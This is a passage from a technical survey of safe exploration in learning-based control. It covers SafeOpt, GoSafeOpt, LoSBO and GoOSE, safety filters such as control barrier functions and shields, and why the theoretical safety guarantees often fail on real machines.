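The obstacle disappears if the filter only has to keep the total violation small. Sridharan and Yoo prove this for a simpler algorithm that tries whatever the optimiser recommends from the optimistic set, without replacing it. Its regret is at most the optimiser's own regret, R_opt. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, this holds and the total violation over T rounds is at most

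min over α of {αT + 20ρE(α)/α},

which is the same limit on total width that appears in the regret bound for their main method.

This is because every query in the optimistic set is safe under at least one remaining candidate. The true q is also a remaining candidate, so a query can violate the constraint by at most the amount the candidates disagree about it. A large violation is possible only where the disagreement is large, and measuring there reduces the disagreement. In the lemma, safe rounds can offset unsafe ones, but this argument bounds the violation in each round separately, so the same limit holds when only the unsafe rounds are counted.

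In the example with the zero seed, the algorithm would step away from zero, perhaps in the unsafe direction, and learn from the result. For linear constraints, the total violation over T rounds grows roughly like √T, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. Most of the violation may come early, when the candidates disagree most. This could be acceptable for a service that occasionally exceeds a response-time target, but a drone may not survive the first few trials.

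### Crossing an unsafe gap

Safe settings often form separate regions with unsafe settings between them. A filter that expands by the slope rule cannot get from one region to another. The rule certifies everything within some distance of a known safe setting, so if that distance spanned the gap, the rule would also certify the unsafe settings in it. If the best setting lies in another region, SafeOpt never finds it.

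*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) gives robots a way to reach safe settings that are separated from the known safe ones by unsafe settings. SafeOpt treats a trial as a single step whose outcome is fixed once it begins, but a robot moves through many states during a trial, and someone can intervene before it fails. GoSafe therefore tries settings it cannot certify as safe, monitors the robot's state, and switches to a safe backup controller if the robot gets into danger.

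It is hard to know when a backup will still work. GoSafe first runs SafeOpt from the robot's usual starting position, then explores other starting states to learn which controllers are safe from each. It tries uncertified settings only after that, and switches to a backup whenever the robot reaches the border of the states known to be recoverable. If a trial finishes without a switch, GoSafe adds that setting to the safe set and explores the region around it.

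The team tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm has to balance upright. They tuned two gains, running 20 trials of ordinary SafeOpt and then 100 trials to learn about starting states. Most of the later trials with uncertified settings ended early because GoSafe switched to the backup. Eventually GoSafe found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell. In two runs, a constrained optimiser that allows unsafe trials found a similar controller after 28 and 18 trials, but the pendulum failed 10 and 7 times, respectively.

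Learning about starting states becomes impractical when the state has more than about three dimensions. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) removes this stage. If the robot's future motion depends only on its current state and its controller, a controller that completes a safe trial would also be safe from any state it passed through, even if the robot reached that state by another route. Every state the robot visits in a safe trial therefore has a backup controller, without any extra trials.

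During an uncertified trial, GoSafeOpt compares the robot's current state x with the stored states. It lets the trial continue only if some stored state s, with its backup controller, satisfies

l ≥ L(‖x − s‖ + Ξ),

where l is the lower bound on the backup's safety margin, L limits how fast safety can change with the state, and Ξ is the furthest the robot can move between two measurements. For example, with l = 0.5, L = 1 and Ξ = 0.1, the robot may be up to 0.4 from the stored state. By the next measurement it can be at most 0.5 away, where the backup is still safe. If no stored state passes the test, the filter switches to the backup with the largest remaining margin.

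Sukhija and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe, including the interrupted ones. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because GoSafeOpt has information and abilities that the theorem doesn't assume. It needs frequent measurements of the state, a known limit on how far the robot can move between them, and the ability to switch controllers mid-trial. The constraint must also apply to the worst moment of a trial, such as the closest approach to a wall. If it limited a total, such as energy used, the parts before and after the switch could each be acceptable but together exceed the limit. The method also cannot help when a trial is irreversible from the start, as when a patient has swallowed a drug.

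Even with backups, a safety filter can leave some regions unexplored. GoSafe is guaranteed to find the best controller only if that controller keeps the robot in states from which GoSafe can learn to recover. If a better controller must move the robot through unfamiliar states, the filter may interrupt it every time. GoSafeOpt rechecks interrupted settings when it learns new backups, but this helps only if another safe trial passes close enough to the unfamiliar states.

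The clearest evidence for crossing a gap between safe regions comes from simulation. Sukhija and colleagues simulated a Franka Emika Panda robot arm reaching for a target, with two settings to tune. A grid search had shown that the safe settings formed separate regions. Over 20 runs of 200 trials, SafeOpt barely improved on the initial controller, while GoSafeOpt found the better region and came within 0.007 of the best score on the grid. About 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, which implies roughly four unsafe trials out of 4,000. These happened during ordinary SafeOpt-style exploration, so the jumps between regions did not cause them.

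In a second simulation, the arm had to follow a path, with four settings to tune. GoSafeOpt had no unsafe trials in 20 runs. A constrained optimiser performed about as well but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials.

The team then tuned three gains on the real arm as it followed a path near a wall. GoSafeOpt found a better controller than a version of SafeOpt designed for larger numbers of settings, and neither method had an unsafe trial in three runs of 50 trials. In one trial, the arm headed for the wall and the backup steered it away. But the team could not establish that the real arm had separate safe regions, so GoSafeOpt may have done better only because it explored distant settings sooner. Three runs without an unsafe trial are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 63% per run.

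### The cost of a thin margin

A filter that can reach the best option may still need a long time if the seed is only just safe. Pacchiano and colleagues measure this for actions with linear rewards and costs. Their known safe action earns r₀ and costs c₀, the cost limit is τ, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Over T rounds with d-dimensional actions, their algorithm's regret is at most of order

(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) · d√T,

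up to logarithmic factors. The bound is large if the safe action performs poorly or if its margin, τ − c₀, is small.

The margin matters because the algorithm approaches the best action along a straight line from the safe one, which requires every point on the line to be an available action. If the margin is m and the cautious estimate of the best action's cost exceeds the limit by u, the algorithm can certify a point m/(m + u) of the way along. With u = 0.1, a margin of 0.4 lets it go 80% of the way, but a margin of 0.1 lets it go only 50%. If the safe action earns a reward of 0.5 and the best earns 1, the shortfall is 0.1 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Both shortfalls shrink as the algorithm learns more about costs, but the same remaining error loses more reward when the margin is thin.

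This bound describes one algorithm, but *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) proves that no algorithm can avoid a similar limitation in a related problem. The paper studies systems with S states and A actions, where each action affects the next state. The learner must find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high total reward while keeping a second expected total at or above a required minimum. Later steps count for less, so only about the first H steps matter, and each total is at most H. The margin ζ is the amount by which the most cautious policy exceeds the minimum.

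The answer depends on whether the final policy may miss the minimum slightly. If it may miss by ε, and its reward may also be ε below the best, the number of samples needed is of order

SAH³/ε²,

which is the same as with no constraint at all. If the policy must meet the minimum exactly, the number becomes

SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²).

Vaswani and colleagues prove that their algorithm achieves this, up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. The strict version therefore needs about (H/ζ)² times as many samples. With H = 10 and ζ = 1, it needs about 100 times as many, and halving the margin ζ raises this to 400.

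The factor comes from the margin the learner must leave for error. If its estimate of the second total may be wrong by e, it has to aim at least e above the minimum. It can do this by following the most cautious policy a fraction e/ζ of the time, but it may lose up to H·e/ζ in reward. To keep this loss within ε, e must be at most εζ/H. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so reducing that error from ε to εζ/H multiplies the number of samples by (H/ζ)².

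The learner in this problem can take its samples from a simulator, where failures do no harm, and only the final policy has to satisfy the constraint. Learning on the real system cannot take fewer samples, because the same algorithm could be run in a simulator. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses this argument to extend the lower bound to learners that must act in the real system, and gives an algorithm that matches it. Learning with a filter that must also keep every trial safe takes at least as many samples. For systems judged by their average reward over unlimited time, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves an upper bound that also grows as 1/ζ².

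An engineer could avoid the extra burden by setting the minimum slightly higher than the machine needs and allowing the final policy to miss it slightly. The policy would then meet the real minimum, but its reward would be close only to the best achievable under the higher one. When the margin is thin, raising the minimum even slightly can rule out much better policies.

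## Why do guarantees proved on paper fail in practice?

The safety theorems behind SafeOpt and GoOSE require β to be calculated from a formula that includes B, an upper limit on the kernel norm of q. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that met this requirement. The 2015 drone experiments and SafeMDP replaced the formula with the constant 2, GoSafe with 3 and GoSafeOpt with 4. The GoOSE experiments also used 3, without the slope limit L, and Turchetta and colleagues say that this β "ensures safety in practice".

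Using a constant β implicitly assumes a limit on the norm of q. The usable formulas for β all add a noise term to B, the bound on that norm, so a valid β is never smaller than B. Setting β = 2 therefore assumes that q's norm is below 2, even if nobody has checked.

### Testing the shortcut

Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions, each with a norm of 10, so a valid β would be above 10. For each function, they simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and fitted a model with the correct kernel. They then checked whether the whole function stayed within intervals of two standard deviations around the model's mean. On average, the function left these intervals in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so large that the intervals must have failed almost every time for some functions and hardly ever for others.

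Not all of these failures would endanger a real run. The measurements covered only a quarter of the range, and many failures may have been in the rest, where a filter would normally certify nothing as safe. The team therefore also ran SafeOpt, with 20 queries per run and a correct slope limit. They set the safety minimum just below each function's average, which made a good part of the range unsafe. With β = 2, 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst of the 100 functions made an unsafe query. The average across all the functions was 3.95% of runs.

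The table compares this shortcut with the valid formula at δ = 1%, using three values of B, and with LoSBO, which relies only on a slope limit and a noise limit. Final performance is the score of the setting the algorithm would choose at the end, on a scale from the safety minimum (0%) to the function's maximum (100%).

| Method | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
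|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

Fiedler and colleagues use the valid formula in a version they call Real-β-SafeOpt. With the correct B, it made no unsafe query in a million runs, but nearly a third of the runs never got started, which explains why programmers prefer a constant β.

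### Why the shortcut often works

Constant values of β have nonetheless worked on drones, robot arms and positioning machines with few or no violations. One reason may be that real machines are easier than these test functions, which Fiedler and colleagues describe as "bumpy" and challenging for the intervals. An engineer can also compensate for a small β by scaling up the kernel. Multiplying the kernel by four doubles the model's initial standard deviation and halves the norm of q, so a β of 2 then covers functions with twice the norm.

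But these clean records are too few to rule out occasional failures. Even if each tuning session had a 3.95% chance of an unsafe query, ten independent sessions would all be clean 67% of the time.

Fiedler and colleagues conclude that these algorithms are "cautious" in practice and do not guarantee safety. Caution may be enough for a robot that can survive a fall. Methods that allow a few crashes may even find better settings, because they can try riskier ones. An unknown failure rate is much harder to accept when a failure could harm a patient or damage an expensive machine.

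### Why nobody can tune the safety settings first

There is no safe period for tuning β by trial and error on the real system, because the guarantee has to hold from the first trial. The clearest sign that β is too small is an unsafe query, which the filter is supposed to prevent.

Estimating the slope limit L runs into the same problem. An engineer has to measure q at several settings to see how fast it changes, and those settings must already be safe. But the steepest slopes may lie just outside the safe region. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a number a at every step. After 100,000 steps, a state of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if a = 0.9999, but grows to about 22,000 if a = 1.0001. Measurements taken with a below 1 would give little warning of this growth.

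The norm limit B is even harder to set, because engineers have no intuition for it. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* concludes that nobody can currently derive a reliable limit from ordinary engineering knowledge. Choosing a very large B for safety doesn't solve the problem. Doubling the correct value prevented more than two thirds of the runs in the table from starting, and an engineer who doesn't know the norm can't tell which values are cautious.

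A value of B that is too low can also look acceptable on average. With B = 2.5, only 0.86% of runs were unsafe, but the theorem's 1% limit applies to each function separately, and the rate for the worst function was 13.4%. An engineer tuning one machine has only one function and cannot tell whether its rate is high.

Newer methods often still need this number. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* relaxes the assumptions about noise but still assumes the norm is known. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the limit to the difference between the real system and a prior model. A good simulator should make that difference small, but the engineer still has to know how small it is.

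### Relying on a slope limit instead

LoSBO doesn't need B, because it certifies queries as safe using only the slope limit L and the largest possible measurement error E. It uses a Gaussian process only to choose among the certified queries, so users can change β, even during a run, without affecting the guarantee.

In the tests, LoSBO also found better settings than Real-β-SafeOpt, even though Real-β-SafeOpt had the correct kernel and norm. Fiedler and colleagues attribute this to LoSBO's use of β = 2, which makes it explore more optimistically. That optimism caused unsafe queries in SafeOpt, but it affects only the search in LoSBO.

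These tests gave LoSBO a correct slope limit L, calculated from the true function with a 10% margin. The method explored well, but the tests don't show how it behaves when L is wrong. On a real machine, L might come from physics or a detailed simulation. Tokmak and colleagues object that both L and the noise limit are usually unknown, and that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. They are right, but an engineer can at least discuss how fast vibration could rise as a gain increases, and a mistake in that estimate is easier to spot than a mistake in B.

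LoSBO also has no guarantee, as SafeOpt does, about how much of the safe region it will eventually explore. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO can get stuck in some unusual cases, although they didn't see this happen in their experiments.

In practice, a safe query can look unsafe. If q(x) is only just above zero, noise can push the reading below zero and trigger an emergency stop. Doubling E in the safety rule shrinks the certified region but prevents these false alarms, because every newly certified query then has a true value at least as large as the biggest measurement error.

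### Estimating the norm from data

*PACSBO* instead keeps the norm limit but estimates B during the run. It generates thousands of random functions that fit the measurements so far and calculates the norm of each. Its estimate must be at least the average of these norms plus a margin for sampling error. For an example function with a norm of 1, this minimum was 5.71 after five measurements and 1.71 after 50. The method assumes the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the true norm. *PACSBO* acknowledges that some functions break this assumption and leaves a proof of safety to later work.

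Tokmak and colleagues supplied the proof, using a different assumption and estimate. They rank the random functions by norm, discard some of the largest and use the largest remaining norm as B, unless a neural network predicts a higher value. They used 1,000 functions, and their settings let them discard nearly 80. With 99% confidence, the resulting B is high enough with a probability of at least 90%. With δ = 1%, the whole run is then safe with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. That guarantee is weak for a machine that must not fail, though more cautious settings would strengthen it.

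On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe queries when B was guessed as 1 and missed the optimum when it was guessed as 25, while the new method stayed safe and found the optimum. The new method also improved the balance of a real pendulum over 30 trials, none of them unsafe. In a larger simulation, its estimate was too low for only two of 200 functions. However, these functions were generated in a similar way to the random ones used for the estimates, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on an unfamiliar machine.

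### Can finite data support the guarantee?

Finite data alone can give a lower limit on the norm but not an upper one, as *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* explains. Any function that fits the data will still fit if a narrow dip is added between two measured queries, since its values at the measured queries don't change. The new function can have a far larger norm, and the dip may be deep enough to make a query unsafe.

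Tokmak and colleagues get an upper limit on the true function's norm by assuming that it comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of their random functions. They acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution the true function comes from, so their random functions amount to a prior belief about it. They defend this by pointing out that fixing B in advance also imposes a prior belief, and that theirs can at least adapt to the data.

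This defence is reasonable, but the new guarantee means something different. The original theorem limits the risk for every function that satisfies its assumptions, whereas the new one limits the average risk over the functions that might have been drawn. An average risk of 1% could mean that one machine in 100 fails every time someone tunes it, while the other 99 never fail.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* explicitly relies on such a prior. The engineer supplies a generator of random functions that could plausibly be q. The method draws many functions that fit the data and uses their highest and lowest values at each query as its interval. It needs no separate norm or slope limit, and the random functions can include sudden jumps. It tuned a real pendulum without a violation, but its guarantee depends entirely on the true function resembling the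 generated ones.

The 2026 paper on superconvergence instead measures the function on finer and finer grids and uses the rate at which the norm of the fitted curve levels off to predict its final value. The predictions were very accurate on test functions. The paper's claim that one of its two methods always gave an upper limit is slightly wrong, since its table lists an estimate of 4.49873 for a true norm of 4.49880 in one of 16 cases. The paper describes its algorithms as "to some extent heuristic" because the theory concerns infinitely fine grids.

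The method also needs exact measurements at up to 513 points for one setting and 6,561 for two, and all of them must be safe to take. An engineer could use it on a simulator or on a controller that already exists as a computer program. It doesn't help with an untested drone, because safe measurements aren't available.

### Wrong kernel settings

Even a correct B is correct only for one kernel. With the Matérn-3/2 kernel and one adjustable setting, assuming a length scale four times longer can multiply a function's norm by up to eight. With the squared exponential kernel, a function with a finite norm at one length scale may have no finite norm at a longer one, in which case no B is large enough.

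Fiedler and colleagues tested Real-β-SafeOpt with a length scale four times too long. They report unsafe queries in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 9.43% (943 of 10,000) for the worst function. An average can't be higher than the worst case, so at least one of these figures must be wrong, but both are roughly ten times the permitted 1%. A length scale five times too short instead made the search much less effective. Replacing a Matérn kernel with a squared exponential one made little difference as long as the length scale was right.

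Many optimisers adjust the length scale as data come in, but the theory behind this is still incomplete. When Turchetta and colleagues simulated a rover exploring Mars, they had an easier way to set it. They fitted the kernel to 1,000 noisy measurements from random places on each map, reasoning that satellite images could provide such data. Measuring a slope from orbit is safe even if driving there is not. A drone has no equivalent source of safe data, because it has to fly with a setting to find out how badly it shakes.

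### More settings to tune

Fiedler and colleagues consider SafeOpt-type algorithms impractical with more than about three settings, because they search over a grid. Removing the grid solves the computing problem, but each measurement certifies a smaller share of the options as safe as the number of settings grows. Suppose every setting runs from 0 to 1 and a measurement certifies everything within a distance of 0.2. A measurement in the middle of the range then certifies 40% of the options with one setting, 13% with two and 0.03% with six.

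A grid-free version of LoSBO was tested on standard functions with two and six settings, and on a single smooth peak with ten. It was compared only with random search, so the results don't show how much the safety rule reduces performance. Tokmak and colleagues instead estimate the norm separately in small cubes around the measured queries, each with its own fine grid. In simulations, this improved robot controllers with six and eight settings, while SafeOpt could barely explore because its grid was coarse. The cubes also let the filter explore smooth regions more freely, but the proof requires the assumption about random functions to hold in every cube.

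### When the system changes

SafeOpt, GoOSE and LoSBO all assume that q stays the same, so they never withdraw a certificate. If a bearing wears out or a battery weakens, a certificate from the first day can still permit a setting that is no longer safe. The rotating drive exceeded its limits in this way when its load changed and the model had no record of the load.

One repair is to let certificates expire. If q can change by at most 0.01 per trial, a lower bound of 0.4 remains valid for 40 trials, after which the filter must measure again. The limit on the rate of change is another number that someone must supply. Repeated measurements can also reveal a change. If a new interval for some query lies entirely below the old one, at least one of them is wrong or q has changed, so the filter should stop relying on its old certificates. The filter gets this warning only after trying a query again,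 which may be too late.

Stenger and colleagues treat safe optimisation and optimisation under changing conditions as separate variants of the tuning problem, but both often arise together on real machines.

### When the constraint misses the harm

Even if every assumption about q is correct, the system can still come to harm, because q may not measure the relevant danger. In the Mars simulation, the constraint was on the slope between neighbouring points 10 metres apart. The rover could climb 30°, and Turchetta and colleagues set the limit at 25° to leave a margin. But the slope between two points at the same height is zero even if a deep ditch lies between them, and a rover can sink into soft sand on level ground. The filter would allow both moves, and a stricter slope limit would not block them.

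More data would not help either, since they only reduce the filter's uncertainty about slope. The optimiser can make matters worse. Suppose 100 controller settings pass a vibration limit, but two of them slowly overheat the motor, whose temperature nobody measures. Choosing a setting at random would overheat the motor 2% of the time. But if driving the motor harder improves the score, those two settings may score best, and a good optimiser will then choose one of them. The safety proof holds even for an adversarial optimiser, but it covers only violations of q. An engineer can add motor temperature as a second constraint, but only after realising that it matters.

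## What changes when each action alters the situation that follows?

When an engineer tunes a controller, each trial starts afresh, so any certified setting can follow any other. This isn't true of a moving robot, because each action affects where it will be next and what it can do from there. Suppose a cart is travelling towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can slow by at most 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 2 metres to stop. If the wall is 1.5 metres away, the cart hasn't touched anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. A filter that only checks whether the next state is safe would have let the cart get into this position. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

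The usual model for such problems is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, the actions available in each state, a rule for what state follows each action, and a reward. The next state may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action. SafeMDP, the predecessor of GoOSE, handles the simplest version, with finitely many states and a known outcome for every action. Only the safety of each state, q(x), is unknown. For a rover, this means that "left" is known to move it one square to the left, but the steepness of the ground there is unknown.

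### A way in and a way back

SafeMDP and GoOSE both add two conditions to the slope rule that certifies a state as safe. The agent must be able to reach the state from those already permitted and then return to them, passing only through certified states both ways.

In an example much like one in the GoOSE paper, an agent starts at state 1 of five states. It can move from 1 to 2 and back, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 3, from 3 to 5, and from 5 to 1. The slope rule certifies every state except 3. State 4 is safe in itself and the agent can reach it from 2, but its only exit leads to 3. State 5 has a safe way back to 1, but the agent can reach it only through 3. The filter therefore permits only states 1 and 2.

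Now suppose more measurements at state 2 certify state 3. The agent can then go round the whole loop, so GoOSE permits all five states.

The formula in the appendix of the GoOSE paper is less strict than the paper's text. It allows any route into a state, even one through uncertified states, so it would permit state 5 from the start. Requiring the route to pass only through certified states fixes this.

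The seed set must meet the same standard, so the agent must be able to travel between any two seeds without leaving the set. A single state where the agent can stay put is enough. GoOSE also applies the reach and return conditions to its optimistic set, so the optimiser can't suggest a state that would be a dead end even under the most optimistic estimate consistent with the data.

In 2016, Turchetta and colleagues tested the two checks separately and together on a terrain model of a 120 by 70 metre patch of Mars. The patch had a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. A rover that checked only slopes soon got stuck. One that checked only return routes used a list of possible moves that took no account of the terrain, so every place seemed to have a way back, and it attempted an unsafe slope after crossing the crater's edge. SafeMDP, which used both checks, explored over 80% of the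 safely reachable area in 525 iterations and stayed out of the crater.

### Finding a safe path across a map

In their 2019 experiments, Turchetta and colleagues gave GoOSE a fixed destination, so it needed no optimiser and only had to find the minimum-cost safe path there. They compared it with SafeMDP, which cannot take a destination into account, and with SEO, which Wachi and colleagues published in 2018.

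The first experiment compared GoOSE with SafeMDP on 800 artificial worlds, 100 for each of eight map sizes from 20 by 20 squares to 90 by 90. SafeMDP needed 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE to find a first path. The second experiment used terrain maps of 16 places on Mars, with four pairs of start and destination on each map, for a total of 64 scenarios. The table gives average results on the Mars maps as a percentage of SafeMDP's.

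| | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the route travelled while exploring | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE took the fewest measurements, but its travel cost was about 18 times SEO's. Turchetta and colleagues had expected SEO to do well on travel cost because it is designed to keep that low, while GoOSE is designed to save measurements. Their conclusion that GoOSE performs as well as SEO or better is therefore wrong about travel, which may matter most for a rover with a limited battery. They suggest that GoOSE could give lower priority to distant targets, but they report no test of this.

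If a path exists within the reachable safe set, GoOSE is guaranteed to eventually find the minimum-cost one, whereas SEO may never find a path.

### Sets that the system never has to leave

Control engineers approach the same problem through *controlled-invariant* sets. A set of states is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some action keeps the system in the set. If every state in the set satisfies the safety constraint, a system that starts inside can stay safe forever. For the cart, with distance d to the wall and speed v towards it, the largest such set contains the states where d ≥ v²/2, because the cart needs a distance of v²/2 to stop.

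GoOSE's return condition is stricter than this. Even if the agent could stay safely at state 4 forever, GoOSE would block the move there because the agent could never go back to explore elsewhere.

Most filters in control engineering assume that the constraint and the system's dynamics are known. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews them within a single framework. As *Physical AI* (2026) summarises it, every such filter has a monitor, which evaluates the proposed action, and an intervention, which replaces the action if it is unsafe. The main types differ in how the monitor works.

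A *reachability* filter calculates in advance, for every state, the smallest safety margin the system would have if it acted as safely as possible from then on. For the cart this is d − v²/2, the distance left after braking as hard as it can. At 4 metres from the wall and 2 metres per second, the value is 2, so the filter lets the cart accelerate. It intervenes only when the value reaches zero, and then it brakes fully. The filter is perfect if the model is exact, but traditional methods can do the calculation only for systems with few variables. Shinde and colleagues note that neural networks can approximate the result for larger systems, but this still requires a precise model.

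A *control barrier function* b(x) is at least zero on a controlled-invariant safe set, and the filter limits how fast b may fall. A common rule is

db/dt ≥ −αb,

where α is a positive number that the engineer picks. The cart can use b = d − v²/2. If u is its acceleration, between −1 and 1, then db/dt = −v − vu, and the rule becomes u ≤ αb/v − 1. With α = 1 and a speed of 2, the cart may accelerate freely at 8 metres, must not accelerate at 4 metres and has to brake fully at 2 metres. This filter therefore steps in earlier than the reachability filter, but more gently. The engineer first has to find a valid b, which is often hard. The bare distance d would not work, because it is still positive at 1.5 metres, when the crash is already unavoidable.

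A *predictive* filter looks for a plan that begins with the proposed action, satisfies the constraints for a limited time and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still. It therefore doesn't need a description of the whole safe set. Suppose the cart is 4 metres from the wall and the optimiser proposes full acceleration for 0.1 seconds. The cart would then be 3.795 metres from the wall, moving at 2.1 metres per second, and would need 2.205 metres to stop, so the filter allows the action. If each command lasted a full second, the cart would end up 1.5 metres from the wall and need 4.5 metres to stop, so the filter would reject it. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies this approach to racing cars and lets an arbitrary control algorithm propose the inputs.

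Searching for a plan takes time, so some predictive filters, such as *model predictive shielding*, test only the proposed action followed by a fixed fallback policy. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares this method with two related ones by the states in which each filter leaves the optimiser alone. Those states depend heavily on the fallback. If the cart's fallback braked at only half strength, the cart would need 4.41 metres to stop after the 0.1-second acceleration, and the filter would reject a safe action.

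For finite models, engineers often use a *shield*, which finds the controlled-invariant set by elimination. It deletes the unsafe states, then every action that might lead to a deleted state, then every state with no actions left, and repeats until nothing changes. In the five-state example with state 3 unsafe, the shield deletes state 3, then the move from 4 to 3, then state 4, then the move from 2 to 4. State 5 remains because the agent would be safe there, although no safe route leads to it. A shield also works when an action has several possible outcomes, but it has to list every state, and ten variables with ten values each give ten billion states.

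### What to do with an unsafe suggestion

Once the monitor has rejected an action, something else has to happen, and each option requires different knowledge.

| Intervention | What happens | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse and ask again | The optimiser makes another suggestion | A safe way to wait |
| Mask | The optimiser chooses only from permitted actions | A list of the safe actions in each state |
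| Replace with a fallback | A trusted policy acts instead | The policy and the states in which it works |
| Project | The system takes the nearest safe action | A description of the safe actions and a measure of distance between actions |

GoOSE rejects an unsafe proposal and queries the optimiser again, which suits a rover that can stand still while it waits. The moving cart gets 0.2 metres closer to the wall with every tenth of a second it waits. Masking avoids this delay by restricting the optimiser to a list of safe actions, which a shield supplies, but such a list is impractical when actions vary continuously.

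A fallback needs only a yes-or-no signal from the monitor, so it works with any optimiser. *Physical AI* points out that the switch must happen early enough to allow for delays. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the cart travels another 0.4 metres before it starts to slow, so the filter has to act while d − v²/2 is still at least 0.4. The filter also needs a rule for handing control back to the optimiser, or it may keep switching between the two.

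Projection changes the optimiser's action as little as possible, which matters when the optimiser is a person. *Safety with Agency* (2025) designs a filter of this kind for motorsport drivers. But the nearest safe action is not always sensible. If a robot is heading straight for a post, steering left and steering right may be equally small changes, and a filter that chooses afresh at every step could alternate between them. The calculation may also fail to finish in time, so *Physical AI* recommends having a fallback.

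The choice among the four interventions can affect how well the optimiser eventually performs, but the safety argument is the same for all of them. Every action the system takes must keep it in a controlled-invariant safe set.

### When the constraint is unknown

The filters from control engineering require a known constraint, while GoOSE learns the constraint but needs a finite list of states. In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024) combine the two approaches for robots that move continuously. They assume that the dynamics are known, that the unknown constraint q has a bounded kernel norm, and that the robot starts in a controlled-invariant safe set, which can be a single position where it can remain at rest.

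The robot looks for a place where the interval for q is at least ε wide, and for a trajectory that reaches it and returns to the safe set within a fixed time. The lower bound on q must be at least zero along the whole trajectory, not only at the point of measurement. The robot makes the trip, takes its measurement, updates the model and plans again. When no such trip exists, it stops exploring.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the robot never violates the constraint and stops after at most n measurements, where

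n / (β²γ) ≤ C/ε²

and C is the same constant as in GoOSE's bound. Unlike GoOSE's limit, this one has no factor of N, the number of reachable options, so it also holds for continuous settings. Prajapat and colleagues avoid the factor by counting all measurements together. Each one is made where the interval is at least ε wide, so the squared widths add up to at least nε². The information gain limits the same sum to Cβ²γ, which gives the bound.

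GoOSE also never measures where the interval is narrower than ε, so the same argument seems to apply, and the factor N in its published bound looks unnecessary. Removing that factor would make the limit 625 times smaller in the earlier example with 625 options, if γ stayed the same.

Exploring everything that is safely reachable requires a further assumption, which the safety guarantee doesn't need. Prajapat and colleagues illustrate the need for it with a pendulum that can rotate in only one direction. An algorithm has to move the pendulum towards the edge of the certified region to learn where an obstacle is, but the pendulum cannot turn back once it gets there, so no safe algorithm can explore this system fully. They assume that the robot can get arbitrarily close to the edge and still return, which they say is true of many cars, wheeled robots and drones.

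Prajapat and colleagues also give a version for reaching a goal instead of exploring everything. It compares the best resting place it can already certify as safe with the best one that might still turn out to be safe. Once the certified one is at least as good, the robot goes there and stops exploring.

### When moves have random outcomes

A rover on sand may skid into a neighbouring square, so planning a safe path does not guarantee safety. The Safe Stochastic Explorer, developed by Shinde and colleagues, adapts GoOSE's two conditions to this case. Before the agent tries to reach a new state, every state it could land in must be safe and have a way back. A state has a way back if the agent can choose actions that never risk leaving the safe set and that eventually return it, with probability one, to the states already permitted. The return may take many attempts.

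The Safe Stochastic Explorer was tested on a simulated ground robot whose intended move succeeded only 35% of the time. Otherwise, the robot slipped diagonally to one side or the other. The comparison was a version of GoOSE that ignored this randomness when planning but could replan if its next intended state looked unsafe. In 80 trials across eight environments, the GoOSE version entered an unsafe state 65% of the time and reached the goal in the other 35%. The Safe Stochastic Explorer reached the goal in all 80 trials without entering an unsafe state. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.7%.

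The method requires known probabilities for each outcome, and its full guarantee applies only to finite sets of states. The version for continuous states drops the return condition, so the robot may get stuck. In 425 simulated runs, this version violated the constraint in 6.8%, compared with 49.8% for the GoOSE-style method, and reached the goal in 70%, compared with 42%. Shinde and colleagues attribute the remaining failures mainly to poor settings for the Gaussian process.

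Another variant reduces β, which lowers the standard of evidence for safety, whenever the robot can find nothing new to explore. It reached the goal in 88% of runs, but violations rose to 9.9%.

### When the dynamics are unknown

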